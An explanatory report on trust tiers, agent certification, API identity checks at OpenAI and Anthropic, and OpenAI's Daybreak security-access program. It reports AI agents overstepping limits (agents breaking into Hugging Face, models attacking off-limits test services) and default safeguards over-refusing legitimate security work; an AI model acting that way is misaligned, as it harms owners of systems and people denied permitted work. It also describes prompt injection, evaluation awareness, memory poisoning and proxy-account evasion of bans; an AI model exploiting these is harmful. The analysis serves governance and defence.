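# Trust tiers in AI deployment and proposals for identifying AI agents

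## What a trust tier is, and what certifying an agent's behavior would require

A trust tier is a level of standing that gives its holder more access or lighter restrictions than other parties get. The holder earns it based on stated evidence and can lose it. Customs services have sorted traders this way since the early 2000s, and AI companies now do the same with some of their customers. Researchers, standards bodies and legislators have proposed identifiers, registries and certificates that could extend the practice to AI agents. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with limited human supervision.

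An AI model may refuse to help a security firm look for weak points in networks the firm has permission to test, because an intruder would ask for much the same thing. OpenAI's Daybreak program reviews such firms and makes the company's models refuse approved firms less often. OpenAI's ordinary screening also blocks legitimate defensive work, according to its *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, and approval lifts some of that screening.

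The AI company Perplexity offers a browser, Comet, whose Assistant can access a user's Amazon account and buy things on the user's instructions. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves and restrict them to the public parts of the site, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a program to a website. The string would have let Amazon recognize and block the Assistant, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains.

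Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on August 4. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the shopper, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the anti-hacking statutes. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left that ruling in place on September 10. Contract and tort claims remain open, and shops still have to decide which agents to admit and on what terms.

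OpenAI starts with a customer it can interview and decides what to let that customer do. Finding flaws is a dual-use capability, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends, because a flaw must be found before it can be repaired or exploited. OpenAI controls such capabilities with safeguards, which include refusals trained into the model and filters that screen requests and answers. Its trusted-access program, Daybreak, relaxes some safeguards for vetted customers. The vetting resembles the know-your-customer (KYC) checks used in banking, which establish who a customer is and what risk they pose.

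When a shopper uses an AI agent on Amazon, the shopper is the agent's principal, the person or organization it acts for. The shopper has made a delegation to the agent, which is a grant of limited authority that the shopper can take back.

Five questions are enough to describe either arrangement, or any other trust tier:

1. Who or what holds the standing: a company, a named person, a piece of software?
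2. On what evidence?
3. What does the holder gain?
4. Who decides?
5. How does the holder lose it?

Amazon's terms already amount to a crude tier under this scheme. Amazon decides on access, and it allows an agent that declares itself to use the public pages, with that declaration as the only evidence. It allows no agent past the login, whatever evidence the agent offers.

### Identity, authorization, accountability and behavior

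Arguments about trusted agents tend to conflate four claims: that the agent is who it says it is (identity), that it is allowed to take a particular action (authorization), that someone is responsible for it if things go wrong (accountability), and that it behaves well.

Most existing work concerns the first three. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers all three with its principle of "traceable identity", under which people should be able to establish which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. For accountability, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose "identity binding", which authenticates a person or company and then links that identity to an agent or its actions. They compare it to license plates. The person's or company's name need not be public, as long as an authorized party can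 find it when something goes wrong.

The shopping agent shows how all three can hold while the fourth fails. Suppose Perplexity had sent the identifying string, so that Amazon knew whose software it was dealing with. The shopper has logged in and told the Assistant to buy a kettle for up to $40, which authorizes the purchase. The shopper's name and card are on file, so someone is responsible for the bill. The Assistant could still pay $39 for a kettle that another listing offers at $25, or follow an instruction that a seller has hidden in a product description, an attack known as prompt injection.

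Amazon raised a version of this concern at the Ninth Circuit, arguing that the Assistant might not select the best price or product. According to Cooley, the judges found the argument weak and abstract. A measured rate of bad purchases would have made it more concrete, but neither identity checks nor permissions provide one.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) gives the example of an agent with valid permission to issue refunds up to a set amount. The authorization system allows a refund under that limit, but it cannot check whether the refund needed a manager's approval or the customer's consent, or whether the company had suspended refunds at the time.

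Writing the manager's approval into the permission rule would help only with conditions someone thought of in advance. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) attribute a more general obstacle to the technology itself. The same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. They write that the credentials companies issue to running software authenticate "the container and not the content".

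Good behavior doesn't establish identity either, since an anonymous agent may shop impeccably. OpenAI's review of a security firm almost entirely concerns the first three claims. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risk, and it makes the customer responsible for staying within the approved scope. If the firm then points its own agent at a network, the approval is evidence about the firm rather than the agent.

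### What a certificate of behavior needs

Behavior-based certification would address the fourth claim directly. A third party would state, based on tests or a record of conduct, that a specified agent behaves in a specified way. This requires a defined subject, a stated behavior, evidence, an independent certifier, a link from the certificate to the agent that is actually running, an expiry rule, a way to revoke the certificate, and a benefit that makes it worth earning. Several of these requirements are routine when certifying an appliance such as a toaster but hard to meet for an agent.

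Start with the subject. "Comet's Assistant" is too loose, because the same product can run on a new model next month. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent as someone has configured it, the individual process running on a server, and the authority that a principal has delegated to any of these. Chan and colleagues add that two instances of one agent, with different users, tools and memories, can behave differently enough to deserve different treatment. A usable certificate would therefore have to name at least the model version, the instructions, the tools and the operator. (Whether "the same" agent persists from one moment to the next is a hard enough question that *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal structure designed to avoid answering it.)

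The certified behavior has to be narrowly defined. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues for certifying task by task, so that permission to compare products does not carry over to paying for them. It also argues that an agent should pass only if it finishes the job, stays within its authorized limits, and leaves a record that someone can review. Somebody also has to decide whose idea of good behavior counts, because a shop may not want an agent to pick the cheapest adequate kettle even when the shopper does.

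Chan and colleagues hold that a certificate should claim only what people can feasibly know about the agent given the state of the science, and they doubt that anyone can yet put useful bounds on whether an agent will *ever* violate a safety constraint. Simple arithmetic supports this doubt. If an agent overspends in one purchase out of a hundred, and the test runs are independent, its chance of getting through 300 test purchases without overspending is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5 percent. So 300 clean runs are decent evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but very little evidence about whether it is one in ten thousand. Even this inference assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the agent acts the same in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is in a test, puts the second assumption in doubt.

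Who certifies an agent matters as much as how. Chan and colleagues give the cautionary example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which sold privacy seals to websites. It often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make, and one study they cite found that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Economists call this adverse selection, since a seal that is easy to get is most useful to those who could not earn trust otherwise. Certifying agents through self-attestation, where applicants simply sign a statement about themselves, would invite the same result. To prevent this, Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and requiring them to disclose their methods.

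Suppose an honest certifier has tested a well-defined agent. A website still has to know that the agent at its door is the one that passed. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) offers a mechanism. The certificate records the model's provider and version, along with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of the list of tools the agent may use. When the agent asks for access, the system computes the hash again from the tools the agent has at that moment, and grants access only if

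$$H(t) = H^{\text{cert}}.$$

If someone adds or alters a tool, the fingerprints no longer match. But the scheme can miss changes in behavior in two ways. For closed-source tools, the hash covers only the public description, so a vendor could change the code without changing the hash. The hash also excludes the agent's memories and preferences, because otherwise every conversation would void the certificate. An agent that has absorbed a malicious instruction into its memory will therefore act differently with the same fingerprint. Remote attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of which software is running on a machine, could strengthen the link, but it also identifies only software and does not check the content of a conversation.

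The same facts imply that certificates should expire. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would bind a certificate to one agent and to specific versions of its code and model, so that any change voids it, and would also set a maximum age. It requires a completeness score of at least 0.95 for every applicable regulatory framework, a level that no agent in its pilot study reached. Under such strict binding, an operator who updates an agent every week would need a new certificate every week, and would soon ask for looser terms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* calls for deployers to have credentials attested again when an agent or its underlying model changes, but does not specify how large a change must be to require this.

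Revocation has had less attention. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) finds no formal protocol for managing an agent's certificate after it is issued. The gaps include what should trigger a new examination, how to withdraw a certificate in an emergency, and what an agent should do if its certificate lapses partway through a job, such as when it has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel.

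### Lighter checks for those with a good record

The last requirement is a benefit that makes the certificates worth having. A company can inspect and correct its own agents. But Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that when agents from different organizations interact, each organization controls only part of the system, and on the open internet no central authority governs the whole. A website there has to check every agent equally or block them all. If it could rely on certificates, it could check agents with a good record less and focus on the others. Developers would then have a reason to build agents that qualify, which Chan and colleagues describe as a race to the top.

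Certification helps less when a counterparty can check the result itself. Someone who buys code from an agent can run the code, and a shop can wait for the payment to clear. Certificates are most useful when the damage shows up late or falls on a third party.

US Customs and Border Protection has offered this bargain since November 2001 through the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism, which had almost 11,000 participants in August 2025, including importers, carriers and customs brokers. *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the program's three levels. An applicant enters the first by submitting documents that show it meets minimum security criteria, such as written procedures for sealing containers and screening employees. It reaches the second when customs specialists have validated its practices, and the third when those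 practices exceed the minimum. A higher level can lower the risk score that the customs agency's software gives a shipment, which makes an inspection less likely and frees officers to focus on riskier or unknown traders.

So the evidence is mostly about how a firm is organized. The EU's equivalent relies more on a firm's history. To become an Authorised Economic Operator, a trader must have complied with customs and tax rules and have no criminal offences related to its business, according to the European Commission. It must also keep proper records and be solvent, which affects whether it can pay for its mistakes. The compliance record is the closest thing here to a behavioral certificate, and it works because a trading firm changes slowly, whereas an agent's operator can replace the model overnight.

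Lighter checks also produce less of the evidence needed to justify them. GAO found that program participants were involved in about 1 percent of the roughly 215,000 security incidents in US cargo in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. That low share offers limited reassurance, because a container that nobody opens produces no recorded incident, and the count left out what field offices found and what participants reported themselves. The EU plans a further level of trust that would partly address this problem. Council of the EU's *Modernising EU customs union* describes "trust and check" traders, who would supply comprehensive data on their goods and in exchange could in some cases release them without active customs intervention.

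The American program has done worst at withdrawal. Its written guidance calls for an analysis after every incident involving a participant, but staff carried out 35 analyses for about 2,200 incidents. GAO traced one air carrier involved in a seizure of prescription medication in September 2021; the file records a decision not to analyze the incident and gives no reason. The carrier was involved in 37 more incidents before the agency suspended it in October 2023. The agency reinstated it in April 2024, and another incident followed the same day, the first of 76 by the end of that fiscal year.

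## Identity checks for ordinary API customers at OpenAI and Anthropic

Most developers who build on a company's AI models never ask for relaxed safeguards. They open an account, add a payment card and connect their software to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Many agents connect to their models this way. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, now ask some of these ordinary customers to prove who they are.

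### OpenAI: documents for models, spending for volume

OpenAI introduced "Verified Organization" status in April 2025. Applicants needed a government ID, which could verify only one organization every 90 days, and OpenAI warned that not every organization would qualify. *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models* (Singh, 2025) reported that the company introduced the check because a small minority of developers broke its usage policies. Singh suggested that OpenAI may also have been motivated by its investigation into whether a group linked to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took large amounts of data through the API in late 2024, possibly to train its own models.

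OpenAI immediately tied access to its newest models to verification. Developers worked out the details in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's forum. OpenAI then had five tiers of API customers, and the lowest three could not use the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini without verifying. Unverified customers on the top two tiers could use these models but could not get summaries of their reasoning. No unverified customer could use the image generator gpt-image-1. Another thread, *03 api access generates a 404 (Not Found) error*, quotes a help text that gives the same division between tiers for o3 and o3-pro.

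Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI models, listed the thresholds for those tiers as $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000 of total spending. A customer who had already spent $250 could therefore use o3 without showing identification.

According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, an organization automatically enters the Build, Launch and Grow tiers once it has bought a total of $5, $100 and $500 of credits, respectively. A higher tier allows more requests per minute and a larger monthly bill, but it does not give access to every model. An organization that has bought $500 of credits in total may use up to $200,000 worth a month. Tying limits to spending is a reasonable way to manage load, but spending is weak evidence of trustworthiness, since someone who is copying a model's abilities also spends heavily.

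Verification has meanwhile become more demanding. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check, and a customer may face either or both. The business check requires an organization's legal name, address and official documents, a description of its activities or intended use, and a tax or registration number if OpenAI requests one. OpenAI may compare this information with official registers and screen for risk. The identity check requires a person to photograph an original, unexpired government ID and take a selfie if asked.

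Each person can now verify only one account or organization, and trying to verify more can lead to blocked access. Under the 2025 rule, one person could have used the same passport to verify about four organizations a year. The organization holds the verified status, although part of the evidence may be a single employee's face and passport.

Approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another. A refused applicant keeps the access they had before. However, OpenAI staff cannot manually override the result, and the company gives no further details about the decision.

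### Anthropic: checks to keep an account

Anthropic began checking some Claude users in April 2026 through Persona Identities, the vendor OpenAI had used to check its applicants a year earlier. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* quotes the company as saying it applies the checks in a "small number of cases". Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, lists only broad triggers: a user's attempt to reach "certain capabilities", or routine platform integrity, safety or compliance work.

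Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, says the company can demand identification when its systems detect signs that someone is reselling Claude without permission, or that an account operates from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail the check.

An individual needs a physical government photo ID and a phone, because Persona may ask for a live selfie. Persona compares the selfie with the photo on the ID and tests whether a live person took it. Someone verifying an organization must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Persona holds the images, and Anthropic, as the data controller, decides how the data is used and how long it is kept. Anthropic's staff can view the records on Persona's platform, for example to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy or store the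 images.

It is unclear how often API customers face such a check. Anthropic's privacy policy that took effect on July 8 covers the Free, Pro and Max consumer plans, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026), a post on a personal blog, says the changes do not apply to corporate or API customers. Anthropic has since added the business check to its help page. It has not disclosed what share of users it expects to check, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

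So the two companies use similar documents for different ends. A developer who passes OpenAI's check gains a model or feature, which makes it a trust tier in the ordinary sense. A Claude user who passes after a warning signal merely keeps the account, so Anthropic's check works more like a checkpoint, except where it guards a particular capability. (Both companies ask for more before they relax safeguards for security work, and legislators have taken up customer checks as well.)

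### What a passed check proves

A passed identity check is good evidence that a real person, holding a document that matches their face, was behind the account on the day of the check. A passed business check shows that a registered business exists. These checks help with accountability because a company that bans a verified person can recognize the same passport if it is used again, whereas a banned email address can be replaced for free. In its note *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, the research firm Forrester expects verification to make users easier to track across accounts and to deter hackers to some extent.

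Neither check establishes a customer's purpose. OpenAI asks organizations how they intend to use its models, but the answer is self-attested. Purpose is hardest to establish in biology, where Anthropic's threat report describes research on new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents. Anthropic concludes that filters cannot reliably identify a user's intent in such work. It wants evidence about the user's account and institution, and a passport would provide only a small part of that. It would offer the most advanced biological capabilities only through trusted-access programs.

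Nor does either check test the customer's competence or the conduct of any agent run from the account.

The person who passed an identity check may not be the one using the account now. A program identifies itself to an API with a key, a secret string of characters, and anyone who copies the key can send requests as the account holder. Anthropic's threat report describes criminals, suspected affiliates of the group ShinyHunters, who stole a company's AI keys from its software vendors. They used one for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. If the key's owner had passed an identity check, the thieves would also have had any access that came with passing it.

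### Evidence from the copying of Claude

The best public evidence on evasion of identity checks comes from distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic objects when competitors use false accounts to distill Claude. Chinese laboratories have an additional reason to hide who they are, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China.

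In February 2026, two months before the identity checks began, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies bought access from proxy services, which resell Claude through large pools of accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

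Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most. It introduced the selective ID checks in April, although it explained them in general terms, as a way to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations.

The copying continued on a larger scale. The September threat report attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives these figures for five of them:

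| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one proxy network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | – |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

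Alibaba's total is about nine times the combined figure from February. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved their traffic to another. The totals don't separate accounts that faced an ID check from those that didn't, so we can't use them to judge how well a check works when it is required. But they show that selective checks left the copiers with plenty of accounts.

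Checking every customer's identity would have made these operations harder, but might not have stopped them all. With a limit of one account per person, Alibaba's operators would have needed some 3,500 people with acceptable documents to sustain their peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But a business check might not have exposed MiniMax, which ran its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious links to its parent. SenseTime bought some of its data from vendors, in the form of transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and those people could all have been genuine customers with valid passports.

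Anthropic caught the February campaigns largely through the accounts' behavior. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronized patterns. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Tens of thousands of variations on a prompt, sent from hundreds of coordinated accounts, looked suspicious even though a single prompt might look harmless.

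Anthropic's largest reported improvement against distillation came in October, when its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new methods had cut the data taken by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) credits safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, the intermediate text the model produces before it answers, which is valuable as training data. Unlike identity checks, these restrictions work even when a customer has given a false identity.

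### Privacy and exclusion

These checks require honest customers to hand over sensitive data. Persona uses a selfie to derive a template of facial geometry, which Gadget Review notes is classified as biometric data. If that data is stolen, customers can't change their faces the way they could change a password. In the 2025 forum thread, OpenAI's customers worried about what would happen to their data if the vendor were hacked or went bankrupt. ID Tech Wire reports a broader concern among privacy advocates that AI companies are collecting identity data from millions of people as a condition of access.

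One developer in the thread argued that OpenAI's process broke an Oregon law on "swiping" driver's licenses. The statute they quoted allows a business to scan a license to verify a customer who pays by a method other than cash, but forbids the business to store or share the personal information it collects. The objection therefore depends on whether photographing a license counts as swiping it, and on what Persona keeps.

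Anthropic says it collects the minimum data, does not train models on it, and limits by contract what its vendors may do with it. It promises to share verification data with anyone other than those vendors only where valid legal process requires it. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* describes a looser rule for personal information generally, which lets Anthropic give it to law enforcement on a "good faith belief" without a court order. If that reading is right, verification data has stronger protection than the conversations it can be linked to.

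OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* answers objectors more briefly, citing compliance and security and ruling out exceptions. Its main concession is that people who decline or fail verification keep their existing access.

That concession helps less when a developer's product needs the blocked model. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a forum user describes uploading an ID, completing the selfie and seeing a message that verification had succeeded. The settings page then showed a rejection with no way to retry, and the developer could not use GPT-5. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, support confirmed that staff could not reset a failed attempt. OpenAI's current rules allow retries or appeals in some cases, and applicants learn from the refusal notice whether they have either option.

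Anthropic offers several attempts and an appeal form, but the stakes are higher because a user can lose the whole account. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* listed four grounds for a ban after verification, including an account created from an unsupported location and use by someone under 18. The newer version mentions only "a variety of reasons", such as repeated violations of Anthropic's policies or terms. Forrester expects Anthropic to have trouble defending the fairness of its appeals to a large number of users. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, before the ID checks began.

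Nationality has become the most contentious issue in these checks. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports a complaint from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, where Anthropic supports Claude. The user, a paying subscriber with a four-year visa, submitted a Russian passport and immediately lost the account. Russian passport holders in Georgia and Armenia reported similar bans. If Anthropic's systems infer residence from passports, they will exclude emigrants who are allowed to use Claude, but nobody has established that this happened. Anthropic's published guidance does not list Russian citizenship as a ground for suspension, and as of October 30 the company had not publicly addressed the complaints.

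## OpenAI's Daybreak: two levels of trusted access for security work

Customers who pass OpenAI's ordinary organization check can use newer models, but those models still refuse much security work. Daybreak offers two levels of access that reduce these refusals for customers OpenAI has vetted. Daybreak Blue covers everyday defense, such as reviewing code for flaws, analyzing malware and checking that a fix works. Daybreak Red covers work that looks more like an attacker's, such as penetration testing, in which a firm tries to break into a system with the owner's permission.

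### From a pilot to Blue and Red

OpenAI launched the program in February 2026 as Trusted Access for Cyber, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security tasks. It had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and added filters to detect suspicious activity. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such restrictions also hinder legitimate work. The program let individuals verify their identity to face fewer restrictions, and research teams could ask to join an invitation-only program with more permissive models.

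In April OpenAI added further levels for customers willing to supply more evidence that they worked in cyber defense. The highest levels got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of the general model trained to refuse less. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Willison (2026), in a blog post of the same title, calls the announcement difficult to follow. He reports that individuals at the time verified themselves with a photo of a government ID, which the vendor Persona processed.

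By May OpenAI offered three levels: the default, GPT-5.5 with trusted access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with two requests. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published flaw, the default model declined and offered defensive tools, while the model with trusted access wrote it. When the user asked to try the demonstration on a live system, only GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed.

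OpenAI reorganized the program into Blue and Red on August 10 and released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red customers. A few days earlier, it had delayed Astra, its next general model, because Astra reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Astra came out in September.

### What applicants must show

Individuals can apply for Blue but not Red, which OpenAI reserves for approved businesses, with a few exceptions. Governments have their own application route. An individual must be at least 18 and on an eligible paid plan, and the program does not operate in every region.

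OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, intended use, risk and ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. A company first fills in an intake form. Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI checks its eligibility and suitability before deciding on a level of access, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. No purchase or contract guarantees a place in Daybreak.

Individuals must also register a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. The key holds a cryptographic secret that nobody can copy off it, so a thief who tricks a member into revealing a password still can't get into the account. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, and OpenAI rejects types that don't qualify. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1 to comply.

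This partly fixes the weakness of one-time identity checks, because anyone who signs in later needs a device that the verified member registered. The member could still lend that device to someone else.

Companies follow different rules and must enforce single sign-on, a login they manage themselves, wherever they use Red. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on November 5, requires a separate approval on top of Red. By default, it also requires a network allowlist. OpenAI then accepts API requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered, so a stolen API key would not work from an outside network. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small initial group of customers to concern that attackers could use the model to make their attacks much more powerful.

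Even after approval, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or a particular API project. Users of the app for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then have to turn on a switch that is off by default. In the API, the customer's software has to include a setting in the request. If a request to GPT-6.1 Terra omits the setting, for example, the standard safeguards apply.

The switch lets an approved employee work under ordinary safeguards and turn on reduced refusals only for jobs that need them. But software can send the setting automatically, without a person making each request, and OpenAI explains how to turn it on for Codex runs that have no user interface. An agent can therefore work with reduced refusals for as long as its operator's configuration allows.

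### The same approval buys less on a stronger model

A customer's level determines only part of what the customer gets. The rest depends on the model, as OpenAI's current rules show:

| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organization has Red | Reduced refusals |
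| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue member who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol keeps the approval but no longer benefits from it. The help pages give no general rule for which models Blue unlocks, but it may depend on how OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability. Astra, which Blue does not unlock, has the top rating, Critical, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Blue does unlock, has the lower rating of High.

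So customers OpenAI trusted with a weaker model are not automatically trusted with a stronger one. They are no less reliable than before, but misjudging them could do more damage.

A user's access also depends on their employer. An employee with Blue access gets reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra if their company has Red approval, but an independent researcher with Blue access does not. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users generally. Riley reported in November that OpenAI was already offering early Astra access through Blue to more organizations and individual researchers.

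### How far apart the levels are

In August OpenAI published results from an internal test, the Advanced Cybersecurity Completion Rate. The test measures how often a model carries out requests for advanced security work instead of refusing them. OpenAI ran each model at its highest publicly available reasoning level:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
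| GPT-5.6 Sol, Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red | 95.0% |

Blue approval makes almost no difference on these requests because it removes filters outside the model, while the model's training still leads it to decline. Red comes with a model that OpenAI trained to accept them. The post doesn't give the number of requests, but in a set of 200, the difference between 1.5 and 2.0 percent would be one request.

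The test covers the kind of work Red is meant for, so it doesn't measure what Blue adds to code review or malware analysis. In OpenAI's May example, trusted access was enough to get a demonstration of a published flaw, which suggests that a middle level can be useful.

Completing a request doesn't guarantee a good answer. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on some of OpenAI's skill tests but did worse on a test of agents' ability to find and report vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. In August, Red customers mostly gained broader permission rather than greater capability. The same may be true of GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI says it beats Astra on most security tasks, but according to Riley, the AI security lab Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps.

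The 95 percent figure also implies a risk. The model usually cannot verify that a user has permission to test a system, so it would probably refuse an impostor with a Red login almost as rarely as an honest tester. At that level, OpenAI relies on vetting and monitoring to stop misuse that refusals would otherwise prevent.

### Contract terms and monitoring

Much of the vetting depends on what applicants say about themselves. OpenAI requires business customers to warrant that their answers are true and to promise to report material changes, and a false answer is a material breach of the contract. Customers may use the access only for authorized defensive work by their own staff, and they are responsible for everything done with their credentials. If OpenAI owes a third party money because of use that breaks the terms, the customer must cover it, and the usual limits on the customer's liability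 don't apply.

These terms give self-attestation more force than a signature alone would, at least for a company with assets to lose. They would do less to deter a shell company like the one MiniMax used to access Claude.

OpenAI also monitors use, and its filters can still block a request after approval, even under Red. Monitoring is harder when a customer has Zero Data Retention, which means OpenAI does not keep the customer's requests and answers. In April OpenAI warned that these customers might face limits on the permissive models. API projects with Zero Data Retention now generally need an additional setup, Private Safety Processing, to use GPT-6 Cyber.

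OpenAI also has a level below the default, which users do not apply for. It has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

OpenAI acknowledges that reduced safeguards increase both the risk that people will misuse the model and the risk that the model itself will misbehave. Vetting customers addresses only the first risk. To address the second, OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to run Codex in a mode that reviews actions needing elevated permissions before the agent takes them.

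After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would stray beyond its assignment. The test gives the model a difficult task in an environment with services that are easy to compromise but off-limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 0.07 percent of graded runs, compared with 5.51 percent for GPT-5.6-Cyber, Riley reports. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

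That is evidence about how the model behaves as OpenAI set it up, but each customer adds its own instructions and tools. OpenAI's published requirements for Red customers don't include testing the agents they build.

### Resale and the partner exception

Daybreak members may not resell their access, pass it on to outside users or build it into a product for customers. Without this ban, one approved company could serve any number of people OpenAI has not reviewed, much as proxy services did when they resold Claude.

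OpenAI makes an exception for approved security firms. Its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cisco among the partners that may use the models in their products and services. Each partner keeps control of the model and does not give its clients access. It agrees with each client on the boundaries of the work and reviews the findings before anyone acts on them.

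Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the capacity to operate models like those in Daybreak, so OpenAI's plan relies partly on partners to serve them. TechInformed notes that this shifts more of the oversight risk onto those partners. They are also exposed to attack. TechInformed cites a report by the security company Guardz in which abuse of remote-management tools, which service providers use to run clients' computers, accounted for 26 percent of detections.

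### How members lose access

An individual can lose access to Daybreak by turning off the required account security, no longer having a qualifying hardware key, or leaving an eligible plan. Correcting the problem does not restore access. After a lapse in account security, the person has to verify their identity again and go through another review, with no guarantee of approval. They keep their ChatGPT account and existing chats.

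Companies can be less sure what would make them lose access. The contract lets OpenAI suspend or end their access at its "sole discretion", without a refund, or demand more documents as a condition of keeping it.

OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue members after finding and correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologized and invited them to reapply under its current requirements, but did not promise to restore their access. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say what had gone wrong or how many people were affected. As with ordinary verification, support staff cannot override the result.

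OpenAI was right to act once it knew that some approvals were based on a faulty check, and it acted far faster than US customs did in suspending the air carrier in its trusted program. But OpenAI left affected users to regain their standing themselves, including any who had qualified all along.

### Biology

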